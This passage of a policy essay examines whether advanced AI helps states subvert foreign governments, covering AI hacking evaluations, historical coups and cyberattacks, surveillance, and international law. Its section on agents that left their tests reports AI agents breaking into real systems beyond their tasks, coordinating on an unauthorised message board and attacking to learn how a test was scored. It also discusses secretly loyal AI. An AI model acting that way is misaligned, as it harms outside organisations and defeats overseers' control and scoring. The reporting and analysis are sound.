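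Somebody who controls such a server could probably also lock officials out of their accounts. The Chinese group apparently passed some of its access to other teams, which could in principle have used it for sabotage. The two campaigns therefore show that AI can do much of the early work of a disruptive operation, but they don't show that it can do the rest. A spy only has to copy files, while a saboteur needs to know what a command will do to a particular pump or payroll system, how soon the staff will notice, and whether they can restore it from a backup. By Ellis's description, the CIA's cyber work before the capture of Maduro was also espionage.

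### What the newest models can break into

The best measurements come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company network. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

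AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for models to find, but Zero Energy has no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of those OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the times and costs:

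| Model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

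The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. No defenders were watching the network, and an alert security team might have stopped some of the runs. But many government networks are less secure than Zero Energy, and a state could attack hundreds of them for the price of one skilled employee.

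Zero Energy imitates an office network, and breaking into an office network does not cut off electricity. AISI has a separate range, Cooling Tower, for industrial control systems, the computers that operate physical equipment. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 tries, after every earlier model had failed. This result is more relevant to sabotage, although a real power station has its own equipment, safety devices and staff.

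Tests on real software and hardware also show rapid progress. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 39 per cent of hard challenges, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite".

A state may soon be able to manage without the best commercial models. In 2025 AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, and the gap has since narrowed. AISI cautions that this does not predict whether open-weight models will match the large gains that began with Mythos Preview.

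### The subversive trilemma

The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argues that cyber operations usually disappoint their sponsors because of a "subversive trilemma". In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), he identifies three things an attacker wants:

- Speed, meaning a short time between starting the operation and producing an effect.
- Intensity, meaning severe or widespread damage.
- Control over the target system and over what the attack does to it.

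Attackers want cyber operations to be fast, damaging and controlled, but improving one of these tends to make the others worse. They work inside systems that somebody else designed and can change at any time. They must find a flaw, learn how the system behaves, and make it do something its owners never intended, all without anyone noticing. Learning a system well enough to control the effects takes time, so an attacker who hurries is likely to do less damage or cause effects nobody planned. Severe damage usually requires access to more machines, which gives defenders more chances to discover the intruder.

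Maschmeyer describes how attackers of a given skill tend to trade off speed, destructiveness and precision. A more skilled attacker could improve on all three and still face that trade-off. AI could therefore make cyberattacks considerably more useful to governments without disproving the theory.

### Stuxnet and Ukraine's power grid

Stuxnet, a piece of malicious software, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has acknowledged it. The software made the centrifuges spin at harmful speeds while showing operators normal readings. By early 2010 it had probably destroyed about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 machines.

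Stuxnet fits the trilemma quite well. It was unusually precise, because its destructive code activated only when it found the particular equipment used at Natanz. But the work took years, and the damage had to stay small enough to look like ordinary breakdowns. Even so, Stuxnet spread to about 100,000 computers, and security researchers discovered it in June 2010. Iran replaced the broken machines, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing.

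The attacks on Ukraine's electricity supply were much more public. In 2015 intruders entered the office networks of three regional power companies through deceptive emails and spent months learning how the companies worked. On 23 December they took over the operators' screens and opened circuit breakers, cutting power to about 225,000 customers for up to six hours. Engineers drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand.

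The second attack, on 17 December 2016, used software that could operate the breakers automatically. It hit a transmission substation near Kyiv and cut about a fifth of the city's electricity consumption for about an hour. The security company Dragos later concluded that the attackers had probably wanted to disable protective devices so that equipment would be damaged when engineers restored the power. A programming mistake prevented this.

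Western governments attribute both grid attacks to Russian military intelligence, which they also blame for NotPetya in June 2017. NotPetya spread through an update to Ukrainian accounting software and destroyed data in ministries, banks and companies within hours. Its makers had little control over where it went, and it spread far beyond Ukraine, even to the Russian oil company Rosneft. The White House estimated the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion. NotPetya had the speed and intensity that the grid attacks lacked, but Ukraine's government survived all three attacks.

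These cases support Maschmeyer, but there are few of them, and the Ukrainian ones involve one sponsor attacking one country. His three qualities are also hard to measure, which makes it tempting to explain any disappointing operation after the fact as a trade-off between them.

### Which of the three does AI improve?

The evidence that AI helps attackers is clearest for speed. The 2015 attackers spent months in the power companies' networks, while GPT-6.2 Astra typically compromised Zero Energy in less than a day. AI can probably also shorten the time needed to understand unfamiliar equipment. The Russian-linked operator took only several days to work out the architecture, components and suppliers of a stolen drone vision system, though Anthropic does not say how long this would have taken without AI. Some delays don't depend on labour, because an attacker may have to wait for an engineer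 to connect a laptop to an isolated network, or build a copy of the target's machinery to test the attack on.

AI could also increase intensity, mainly by letting a small team attack many organisations at once. In one criminal case in Anthropic's report, AI agents did nearly all the work and collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. A state could use the same approach against every ministry in a capital, and repair crews who can restore three power companies in an evening might struggle with thirty. The harm to each organisation would still depend on its backups and on whether its staff could work by hand. Another criminal group claimed it could remotely control electric car charging at the homes of an energy company's customers. Switching many chargers on and off together could in theory disturb a grid, but nobody has shown that this group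 controlled enough of them to do so.

The evidence on control is much less encouraging for an attacker. People kept control of the important decisions in the Chinese campaign, and their reviews took only minutes. But someone who approves an attack that quickly has to trust the AI's description of the target, and Claude's descriptions were sometimes false. An invented password would only waste the attacker's time, but a mistake about which circuits feed a hospital could kill people.

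### Agents that left their tests

In 2026 several AI agents entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The largest incident began in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted it could have reacted sooner.

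Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents involving Claude models. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. AISI deliberately allowed internet access in a separate test, in which Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

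These incidents don't show how often an agent would disobey a military operator. The developers had turned off the cyber safeguards, and in the four Claude cases the models had false information about where they were. A search of about 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's wider records also found no other cases of similar severity. But the nine runs in AISI's test are worrying for anyone planning a covert operation, because an agent attacking a foreign government would also need a connection to the outside world.

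Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. An intelligence service might welcome that willingness, but its agent could also attack a company in an allied country to reach the target more easily. Such an attack could expose the sponsor, which may also be legally responsible for it.

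Clearer instructions could restore some control. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites an AISI experiment in which the model launched attacks outside its assignment in about 12 per cent of simulations, but in only 0.4 per cent when the testers explicitly barred internet access. A ban on accessing specific networks might work similarly well, but an operator who sends out thousands of agents would still have to expect a few to ignore it.

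### Do cyberattacks force governments to give in?

The best-known statistical study of cyberattacks in war is *Invisible Digital Front* (2019), by Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov. They compared the timing of more than 1,800 cyberattacks with that of about 26,000 violent events in Ukraine between 2014 and 2016. If cyberattacks had helped one side on the battlefield, the fighting should have changed after them, but they found little or no such effect. Hackers on both sides also had difficulty responding to battlefield events, and data from Syria gave similar results.

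Attackers have not fared much better outside war. In July 2022 a cyberattack closed many of Albania's online government services. Albania and the United States blamed Iran, which objected to Albania's sheltering of the MEK, an Iranian opposition group. Albania did not expel the group, and it cut diplomatic relations with Iran. Convincing threats are also hard to make, because attackers who prove they are inside a network show the defenders where to look.

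A cyberattack can badly harm a government without forcing it to make concessions. In April 2022 the criminal gang Conti encrypted computers at Costa Rica's finance ministry, disrupting tax collection and customs for about two months. The new president, Rodrigo Chaves, declared a national emergency on 8 May, and Conti then said it wanted to overthrow the government. Officials switched to paper forms, refused to pay the ransom and stayed in office. The same attack by a foreign state would count as destabilisation, but Conti's attack did not come close to toppling the government.

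People who expect AI to change this record can fairly reply that the attacks predate capable AI agents. Kostyuk and Zhukov describe cyberattacks as "not (yet)" effective tools of coercion, and most of the attacks they counted were minor, such as flooding websites with traffic. Hackers who needed months to prepare could hardly keep up with a battle, but an agent that breaks into a network overnight might. A state could also use such an agent to repeat an attack each time the victim recovered.

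That reply is convincing about speed and scale, but better software will not necessarily change how people respond to the damage. In the autumn of 2022, Russian missiles and drones damaged roughly half of Ukraine's energy system, and millions had long blackouts in cold weather. This was far more destructive than the 2015 and 2016 cyberattacks, yet the government neither fell nor surrendered. An AI-run attack on the grid would probably do less lasting damage than missiles, since most of the equipment would still work after engineers regained control.

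A short communications failure could be more dangerous during a coup, when officers need to find out whether it has succeeded. An hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine in February 2022, an attack attributed to Russia disabled tens of thousands of modems on the Viasat satellite network, which the Ukrainian military used. Ukrainian forces had other means of communication and kept fighting. A small country with a single telephone network and a divided army would be more vulnerable, so AI-run disruption is most likely to matter when it supports people who are already prepared to take power.

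### Faster fixes, slow patching

Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in November 2026 that developers had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month in the core of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). But a fix protects only the organisations that install it. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts by exploiting a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier.

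*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC's Dave Chismon thinks AI currently favours attackers. Defenders cannot yet use AI as freely. An administrator who lets an agent change a hospital's network has to worry about cutting off the intensive care unit, but an attacker can fail and try again. Power companies have the same problem, since they often cannot restart control equipment to install a new patch as soon as it appears.

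Until September, officials had seen record numbers of patches but no comparable rise in attacks. On 24 November, the NCSC described a "marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were combining freely available hacking frameworks with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new, so a government can still prevent much of the harm by installing updates promptly, removing old accounts and keeping offline backups. The governments least able to do this are often poor or badly divided, and some are also the easiest to overthrow by other means.

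Some of the cryptography that internet security depends on may also need repair. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in it while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers. Neither company named the affected methods or explained how practical an attack would be.

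The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports two American assessments of the danger from these encryption flaws. The National Security Agency (NSA) called their discovery a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, while three federal bodies, including the NSA, said in a statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Both could be true if an attack is difficult now but could expose secrets that must stay safe for years.

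The companies told the US government about the flaws before they told the public, so American agencies have had more time than other governments to protect themselves and possibly to exploit the flaws. If the flaws allow practical attacks, a foreign intelligence service could read a government's messages or forge the digital signatures that identify genuine software updates. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their own encryption in the first half of 2027. A finance ministry with twenty-year-old software will probably take much longer, and new encryption cannot protect messages that a foreign intelligence service has already copied.

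## Would more capable AI make it easier to topple a government?

People who think that it would usually rely on four premises, though they seldom set them out together:

1. Shortages of skilled people, the risk of exposure, high costs and ignorance of the target have limited what foreign states can do.
2. AI loosens these limits, and an AI system is less likely than a human employee to refuse an order or leak it.
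3. The attacker gains more from AI than the government under attack.
4. A foreign power can use AI to keep the successor government in office.

Lasting regime change would become much easier only if all four were true. A state that merely wants to destabilise a rival does not need a successor government.

### Was skilled labour the main limit?

The historical record only partly supports the first premise. Many operations failed because they were exposed or because their planners knew too little about the target, but a superpower could nearly always find more people and money. More staff in Washington would not have changed how the target's army officers behaved, which was the main reason the operation in Guatemala succeeded, where Árbenz's officers wavered, and the one in Cuba failed, where Castro's held firm.

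With an AI system that read every intercepted message from Cuban barracks, Kennedy could have learned before the Bay of Pigs invasion that the new army was loyal to Castro. The sensible response would have been to cancel the invasion. Better knowledge of a target would therefore raise the success rate partly by leading states to abandon attempts likely to fail.

AI's labour savings matter more in O'Rourke's trade-off between an operation's size and its secrecy. If three people with AI agents can do the work of three hundred, an operation can be large and still hard to detect. Saving labour also helps governments without a big intelligence service. According to Anthropic, a single operator ran the UAE's whole influence campaign. AI may increase the number of states that can attempt such operations more than it improves the results of the most experienced states.

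### Recruiting agents without speaking their language

One case in Anthropic's September 2026 report bears on whether AI can make up for an operator's ignorance of a target. An operator who worked in Chinese and knew no Arabic used Claude to approach people in Syria with possible access to Uyghur units of the new Syrian army. The Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people from the Chinese region of Xinjiang, and Beijing regards these units as terrorists. The operator had collected messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels, which Claude turned into profiles of people who might be open to an approach because they were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned. Claude also drafted messages in Syrian dialect, translated the replies as they arrived, and checked the deception for mistakes while playing the role of an Arabic-speaking expert.

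The operator offered money for reports on the units, but Anthropic does not say whether anybody accepted. The operator also singled out people with relatives in Xinjiang. AI could find these people, but the threat came from the Chinese police, who could reach their relatives. Anthropic believes, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security.

Claude refused some of the worst requests, including help with covert interrogation, so refusal is still possible when a state uses AI. But an intelligence service could run an open-weight model without safeguards to avoid such refusals and to avoid leaving the records Anthropic used to reconstruct this operation.

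A plot is less likely to leak if fewer people know about it. A CIA officer in the Cold War put the chance that the police had infiltrated a resistance cell of ten people at 50 per cent. If every member carried the same independent risk, that is about 7 per cent each, so a cell of three would face a risk of about 19 per cent and a network of thirty about 88 per cent. But AI most easily replaces analysts, translators and programmers at the sponsor's headquarters, whereas the informers were among the locals who carried the messages and guns. A coup still needs those locals, so it is easy to overestimate how much AI would reduce leaks.

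### Which coup mechanisms work from abroad?

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, examines what happens when rulers no longer need human cooperation. It focuses mainly on a president, general or AI company executive who seizes power at home. Such a person has always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and AI that can do their jobs would remove that check. The report describes three mechanisms, some of which apply to foreign operations much more than others.

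| Mechanism | How it works at home | Does it work from abroad? |
|---|---|---|
| Singular loyalty | AI systems that replace soldiers or officials obey one leader | Hardly, because a foreign state does not command the target's forces |
| Secret loyalty | AI systems seem to serve an institution but obey a hidden master | Yes, if the foreign state supplies the systems or tampers with them |
| Exclusive access | A few people control far better AI than anyone else for hacking, weapons design, persuasion and planning | Yes, and a foreign state may already have such access |

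AI systems loyal to one person could still help a foreign state's local partner. Forethought points out that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other forces did not intervene. A dissident general with foreign drones that obeyed only him would need to persuade even fewer soldiers. However, someone would have to smuggle in the drones, and their origin would probably be obvious.

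The most distinctive danger for countries that import their weapons is that the AI in those weapons could be secretly loyal to someone else. Espionage offers a precedent. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged cipher machines to governments around the world. A rigged system that controlled armed drones could let its sponsors use force as well as read messages, though the target would first have to give it control of much of its army. Forethought judged in 2025 that hiding a loyalty in a prominent model would be very difficult, but expected this to become easier as AI took over AI research. It recommends that armies buy from several independent suppliers, which is easier for rich countries than for poor ones.

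Exclusive access fits foreign operations best. In one of Forethought's hypothetical scenarios, most of a country's officers take advice from the same AI system. A few plotters hack it and use it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded, much as earlier plotters used captured radio stations. A foreign intelligence service could also do the hacking. But the plotters in the scenario still have to occupy government buildings, so the foreign service would need partners inside the country.

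All three mechanisms depend on capabilities that Forethought described in April 2025 as far beyond what AI could do at the time. AISI's tests show that AI has since advanced quickly in hacking, but no army has replaced its soldiers with machines.

President Árbenz of Guatemala fell because his army refused to fight, and machines that always obeyed him would have fought. A president who replaces soldiers with such machines can more easily seize more power, and is harder for a foreign state to remove unless that state can take control of the machines.

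### Surveillance favours the incumbent

Of the four premises, the claim that attackers gain more from AI than their targets is probably the weakest when an operation depends on a secret network. Mali is the clearest example of how AI could help a government detect one. According to Anthropic, a consultant probably based in the capital, Bamako, used Claude to build a system called Lakana 360 for the country's state intelligence service. It covers all three national mobile operators and about 25 million SIM cards, and collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It can recognise people by voice after they change SIM cards, flag those who use encryption, infer secret meetings and raise an alert when somebody on a watch list enters a chosen area. The consultant also had Claude remove the warrant requirement from the part that writes a dossier on any phone number.

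Those functions target what plotters do. The East German secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and well over 150,000 informers to watch some 16 million people. Phone records cannot replace an informer in the next flat, and nothing public shows how well Lakana 360 works. Even so, a poor state with one consultant could attempt surveillance on this scale. American covert attempts against Soviet allies usually failed, partly because the police there had destroyed or infiltrated the opposition. If AI gives many other governments similar knowledge of their citizens, covert attempts against them could become harder too.

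AI has also saved labour in China, which already had plenty of police. Anthropic reports that an intelligence unit for religious affairs once had many teams of analysts but now consists of one office, which uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Its files on Catholic, Tibetan Buddhist, Falun Gong and Taiwanese Christian figures included scandals and other possible leverage. In a separate case, a police academy student got Claude to name ten private citizens for "control", which can mean close monitoring, coercive questioning or stopping people from submitting complaints. Claude had refused an earlier version of the request. A local state security bureau had written a manual on using AI for this kind of work.

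Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says that AI is making surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing who governments watch, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*. Klein has also seen banned users move to open-source models. Mali's system runs entirely on local models, so Anthropic could stop the consultant's work but not switch off the system.

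Attackers can use a government's surveillance system against it. A database that shows where every officer sleeps is extremely valuable to anyone who breaks into it. The Russian-linked operator behind the North African intrusion also got into live camera feeds through flaws in streaming services. Insiders are also a danger, because plotters often come from within the security services and could use the system to watch the president's loyalists.

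Surveillance of citizens also does little to protect a leader from an air raid. Iranian security units profiled thousands of people, with one unit profiling 6,388 in a single year. The United States and Israel still killed Khamenei, though the Islamic Republic survived his death. Together, Iran and Venezuela suggest that AI may help attackers find a leader and help governments suppress a movement, which would make it more useful for changing a leader than for changing a political system.

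Dissidents can use AI too. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei imagined everyone carrying an AI coach as skilled as Srđa Popović, who helped bring down the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević in 2000. Such a coach could give good advice on organising a strike. But in Mali, using an encrypted connection to reach it could itself attract the intelligence service's attention.

### Could AI replace officials and police?

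Many of the governments that the United States covertly brought to power did not last. A new government needs people to collect taxes, repair power lines and patrol the streets, and those people can resign, strike or join the resistance. Forethought argues that advanced AI could remove this dependence by doing the officials' work and controlling robots that do the rest. It cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which mass production could reduce to less than $1.

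More capable AI would make it easier to replace the office staff a government loses when it is toppled. After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the American-led authority dismissed tens of thousands of members of Saddam Hussein's party from public jobs, and ministries lost much of their experienced staff. If today's AI agents had been available and had access to the records, they could have handled pensions, import licences and payrolls in Arabic within weeks. Somebody would still have had to decide who should get disputed land or a government job. People who regard their government as a foreign puppet would probably be no more willing to accept such a decision if software made it.

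Policing is much harder to automate. A crude rule of thumb in American counterinsurgency doctrine calls for 20 security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants. By that rule, Iraq, with about 25 million people, needed a force of 500,000, but the coalition occupied it with fewer than 200,000 troops. If AI had allowed each officer to do the work of four, the country would still have needed 125,000. A new government could use a system like Lakana 360 to find out where its opponents were meeting, but it would need armed people to go there and arrest them.

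AI might change an installed government's relationship with its patron more than its relationship with its public. O'Rourke found that the installed leaders who stayed useful to Washington were those who could not survive without its aid. A government that kept its tax system and police files on its patron's servers would be permanently dependent in the same way, because the patron could switch the servers off. Its citizens would also have more reason to call it a puppet.

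Cheap and capable robots would weaken this objection considerably. A ruler with robot police and oil revenue could ignore a general strike for years. No foreign power has tried to run even a town this way, so the fourth premise depends on robots that don't yet exist but that AI progress may make possible.

### Weak states and nuclear-armed rivals

The four premises are closest to being true for a small, poor and divided state. Such a state has few people to defend its networks, buys its telephone system and weapons abroad, and may already have officers who want to take power. But foreign powers could often overthrow such governments before they had AI. AI would make an attempt cheaper and open it to more sponsors, but it would not solve the problem of what comes after the overthrow.

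A nuclear-armed state can threaten to destroy an attacker's cities. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AI is very unlikely to remove this threat. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks, but Fearon uses the term for everything from current models to systems far beyond human ability.

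To invade a nuclear state safely, an attacker would have to destroy all its nuclear weapons at once or intercept every one that survived. Destroying them all would require finding every submarine, mobile launcher, bomber and hidden warhead at the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole attack. The defender can add decoys, choose routes at random and disconnect its control systems from outside networks. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb that agents had already smuggled into a city. North Korea has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its weapons make it very dangerous to invade.

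This argument is convincing about invasion but less so about subversion. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads in 1991, but they did not stop its republics from leaving. Amodei similarly worried in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that AI surveillance and propaganda might be enough to take over a country without any clear moment at which a nuclear response would make sense.

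Fearon thinks it is fanciful that an AI could make most of a population believe whatever its owner wanted, and expects AI propaganda to produce more distrust and division. The persuasion research so far supports him. Russia, China and North Korea also have powerful security services, which AI surveillance is likely to strengthen. A foreign state could still destabilise one of these governments, but that would be dangerous for the sponsor too, because the country may lose track of its nuclear warheads, or its leader may blame a foreign power and threaten to use them.

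### What would make a lead in AI decisive?

A lead is decisive against a country if the leading state can use it to overcome that country's best defence before the country or a willing ally catches up. A lead that was decisive against Mali might be of little use against Russia. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang make a similar distinction in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They use "subnuclear dominance" for an advantage that would let a state subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence still worked, for example through a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would also overcome nuclear deterrence and leave every rival at that state's mercy.

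The usual explanation of how such a lead could arise is that AI will take over AI research. Amodei, quoted in a post by Lockwood, writes that AI may be only one or two years from building its next generation without human help. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at perhaps 100 times human speed. They suggest that if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. A rival six months behind would then lack the equivalent of five years of progress at the old speed. The leader could also increase its advantage by using its early profits to buy more chips.

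The spread of ideas and models works against this, as employees change jobs, spies steal files and companies publish open-weight models. AISI found that open-weight models are only months behind the frontier in hacking. But a country that copies a model still needs chips to run it. With a hundredth of its attacker's computing power, it could run far fewer agents to search its networks for intruders.

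Physical production takes time as well. Suppose a rival is eight months behind. An attacker can use a new hacking method within days, so eight months is plenty of time to exploit it. But if the leading state designs a new drone and needs two years to build the factories, its rival will have had the same design for sixteen months when the first drones appear. A rival that builds factories faster could have its drones ready first. Fearon adds that an army has to reorganise around a new weapon, which involves thousands of decisions by people who disagree. A lead of months is therefore more likely to be decisive in cyber operations than in war.

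The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, has tried to list the dangers without assuming that a decisive lead is coming. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, told a US Senate subcommittee that AGI might:

- produce a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that left the victim unable to strike back in kind;
- shift the balance of power between states;
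- help people without expertise to build dangerous weapons;
- act independently and escape human control;
- make the world less stable as states race to develop it.

A wonder weapon or a shift in power would matter most to a state that wanted to overthrow foreign governments. Mitre qualifies the importance of being first, noting that military history has usually favoured the states that adopted an invention best. Fearon replies that neither a wonder weapon nor a shift in power is likely enough to justify an intensive arms race or a pre-emptive attack, mainly because he expects nuclear deterrence to survive. He is more worried about terrorists with biological weapons. His argument applies to the United States, China and the other nuclear powers, but most governments have no nuclear weapons of their own and are more exposed.

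### Should democracies try to build a lead?

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even a temporary one. It would secure its own supply of chips, develop AI quickly and restrict its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking machines. The coalition would use AI for "robust military superiority" while offering its benefits to any country that supported the coalition's strategy. This would gradually isolate its opponents until they were better off accepting the same offer than competing.

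The best argument for this plan is that somebody may get a lead anyway, and a coalition answerable to voters and courts is less likely to abuse it than the Chinese Communist Party. The plan also relies mostly on inducements rather than overthrowing governments. But a coalition with that much military superiority could remove governments that refused its offer, and the United States has removed elected governments before, including Guatemala's.

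The physicist Max Tegmark objected in 2024 that the race itself is the danger. He argued that nobody knows how to control AI far more capable than people, so the winner could lose control of what it had built. Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals would try to stop the leader before it won. They describe an American version of the plan, a secret-weapon project in a desert compound that would be visible to satellites and within range of missiles. They think China would have strong reasons to attack or sabotage the project before it succeeded.

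By 2026 Amodei was giving more attention to abuse by the leaders themselves. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he counted democratic governments and AI companies, as well as the Chinese Communist Party, among those who might use AI to seize power. He warned of swarms of millions or billions of armed drones and of AI that could break into any computer system in the world, according to UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence*. He still wanted democracies to arm themselves with AI, but not to use it for mass surveillance or propaganda against their own citizens. He also called for tight export controls on chips.

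UIC Law Library criticises him for treating the commercial race as inevitable when executives like him choose to take part in it. The Decoder, a technology news site, notes that Anthropic supplies Claude to classified networks through partners such as Palantir, whose software American immigration officers use to track migrants. It warns that products meant to defend democracy against foreign autocrats could strengthen autocracy at home. Restrictions on domestic surveillance would not by themselves stop a government from using its lead in AI against another country's citizens.

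### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues would prefer that nobody gain a decisive lead. They argue that a state close to one should expect its rivals to disable its AI project, and that this expectation will deter it from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The possible attacks escalate from spying and covert interference in a model's training, through open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, to missiles and wider hostilities.

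The proposal has strengths. It needs no treaty, and large data centres are hard to protect. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building one underground would take three to five times as long, and insiders and hackers could still reach it. The group also believes the superpowers already face mutual threats of sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also considers this a possible default, and notes that states have often sabotaged one another's military projects.

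But deterrence works only if each side can recognise what will provoke an attack and who carried one out. Training runs often fail for ordinary technical reasons. Hendrycks and colleagues see this as useful cover for a saboteur, but a government could also confuse a bug with an attack. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND argues that covert attacks weaken any threat of retaliation because the victim may not know whom to punish. Mueller also doubts that China would necessarily want to stop an American project. It might prefer to let American companies do the expensive research, steal the results and put them to use faster.

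Fear of a rival's lead in AI could cause a conflict even if the lead would never have been decisive. Mitre warned the senators that what states believe about a rival's AI could matter as much as what it can do. There are precedents for such fears, including in the early 1960s, when the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but did not attack. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the greatest danger would be a long period when nobody knew how close anyone was, so faster and more open development might be safer. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, replies in the same volume that speed makes companies and governments careless, and that a state could feel compelled to strike first if it believed a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent.

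Openness would probably help more than speed, since governments that race rarely show each other their work. Hendrycks and colleagues also favour inspections, so that rivals could tell a dangerous project from a data centre running ordinary chatbots. Without inspections, an intelligence service that overestimated a rival's progress could persuade its government to sabotage a harmless facility. Even a stable standoff based on accurate information would do little for small states. Mali cannot credibly threaten an American or Chinese data centre, so it would benefit only if a larger power wanted to stop the same project for its own reasons.

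## What does international law forbid?

States that cannot threaten a great power's data centres depend heavily on legal rules for protection. Two rules are especially important. One bans states from using force against each other, and the other, the non-intervention rule, bans them from coercing a state in matters it may decide freely. Both apply whatever tools a state uses, so using AI does not make an unlawful operation lawful.

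### Force and intervention

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, the 1945 treaty that founded the United Nations, bans states from threatening or using force against another state's "territorial integrity or political independence". The two exceptions are force authorised by the Security Council and self-defence, alone or with allies, against an armed attack. A government may also invite foreign troops in. Lawyers disagree about how early a state may act against an expected attack, and the United States and Israel would need a permissive rule to justify starting the war on Iran in February 2026.

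The non-intervention rule is customary law, which means that it arises from what states generally do in the belief that the law obliges them. The leading judgment is *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), in which the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court for disputes between states, ruled on American support for the Contra rebels. An intervention is unlawful if it meets both parts of the Court's test:

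1. It concerns a matter that the target state may decide freely, such as its political system or its foreign policy.
2. It uses coercion.

The Court found coercion most obvious where a state uses force itself or supports armed subversion. The United States broke both the ban on force and the non-intervention rule by arming and training the Contras. Giving them money broke only the non-intervention rule, and cutting aid to Nicaragua and trade with it broke neither rule. A great power may therefore be acting lawfully when it threatens to cut aid if voters elect a candidate it opposes, which is one of the kinds of open intervention Levin counted.

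The judges also rejected Washington's political reasons. They held that a state's ideology, alliances or large army cannot justify intervention, and that force is not an appropriate way to protect human rights. The United States' legal defence was that it was protecting Nicaragua's neighbours from armed attack. The Court noted that the United States had never claimed a legal right to help an opposition whose cause it thought worthy.

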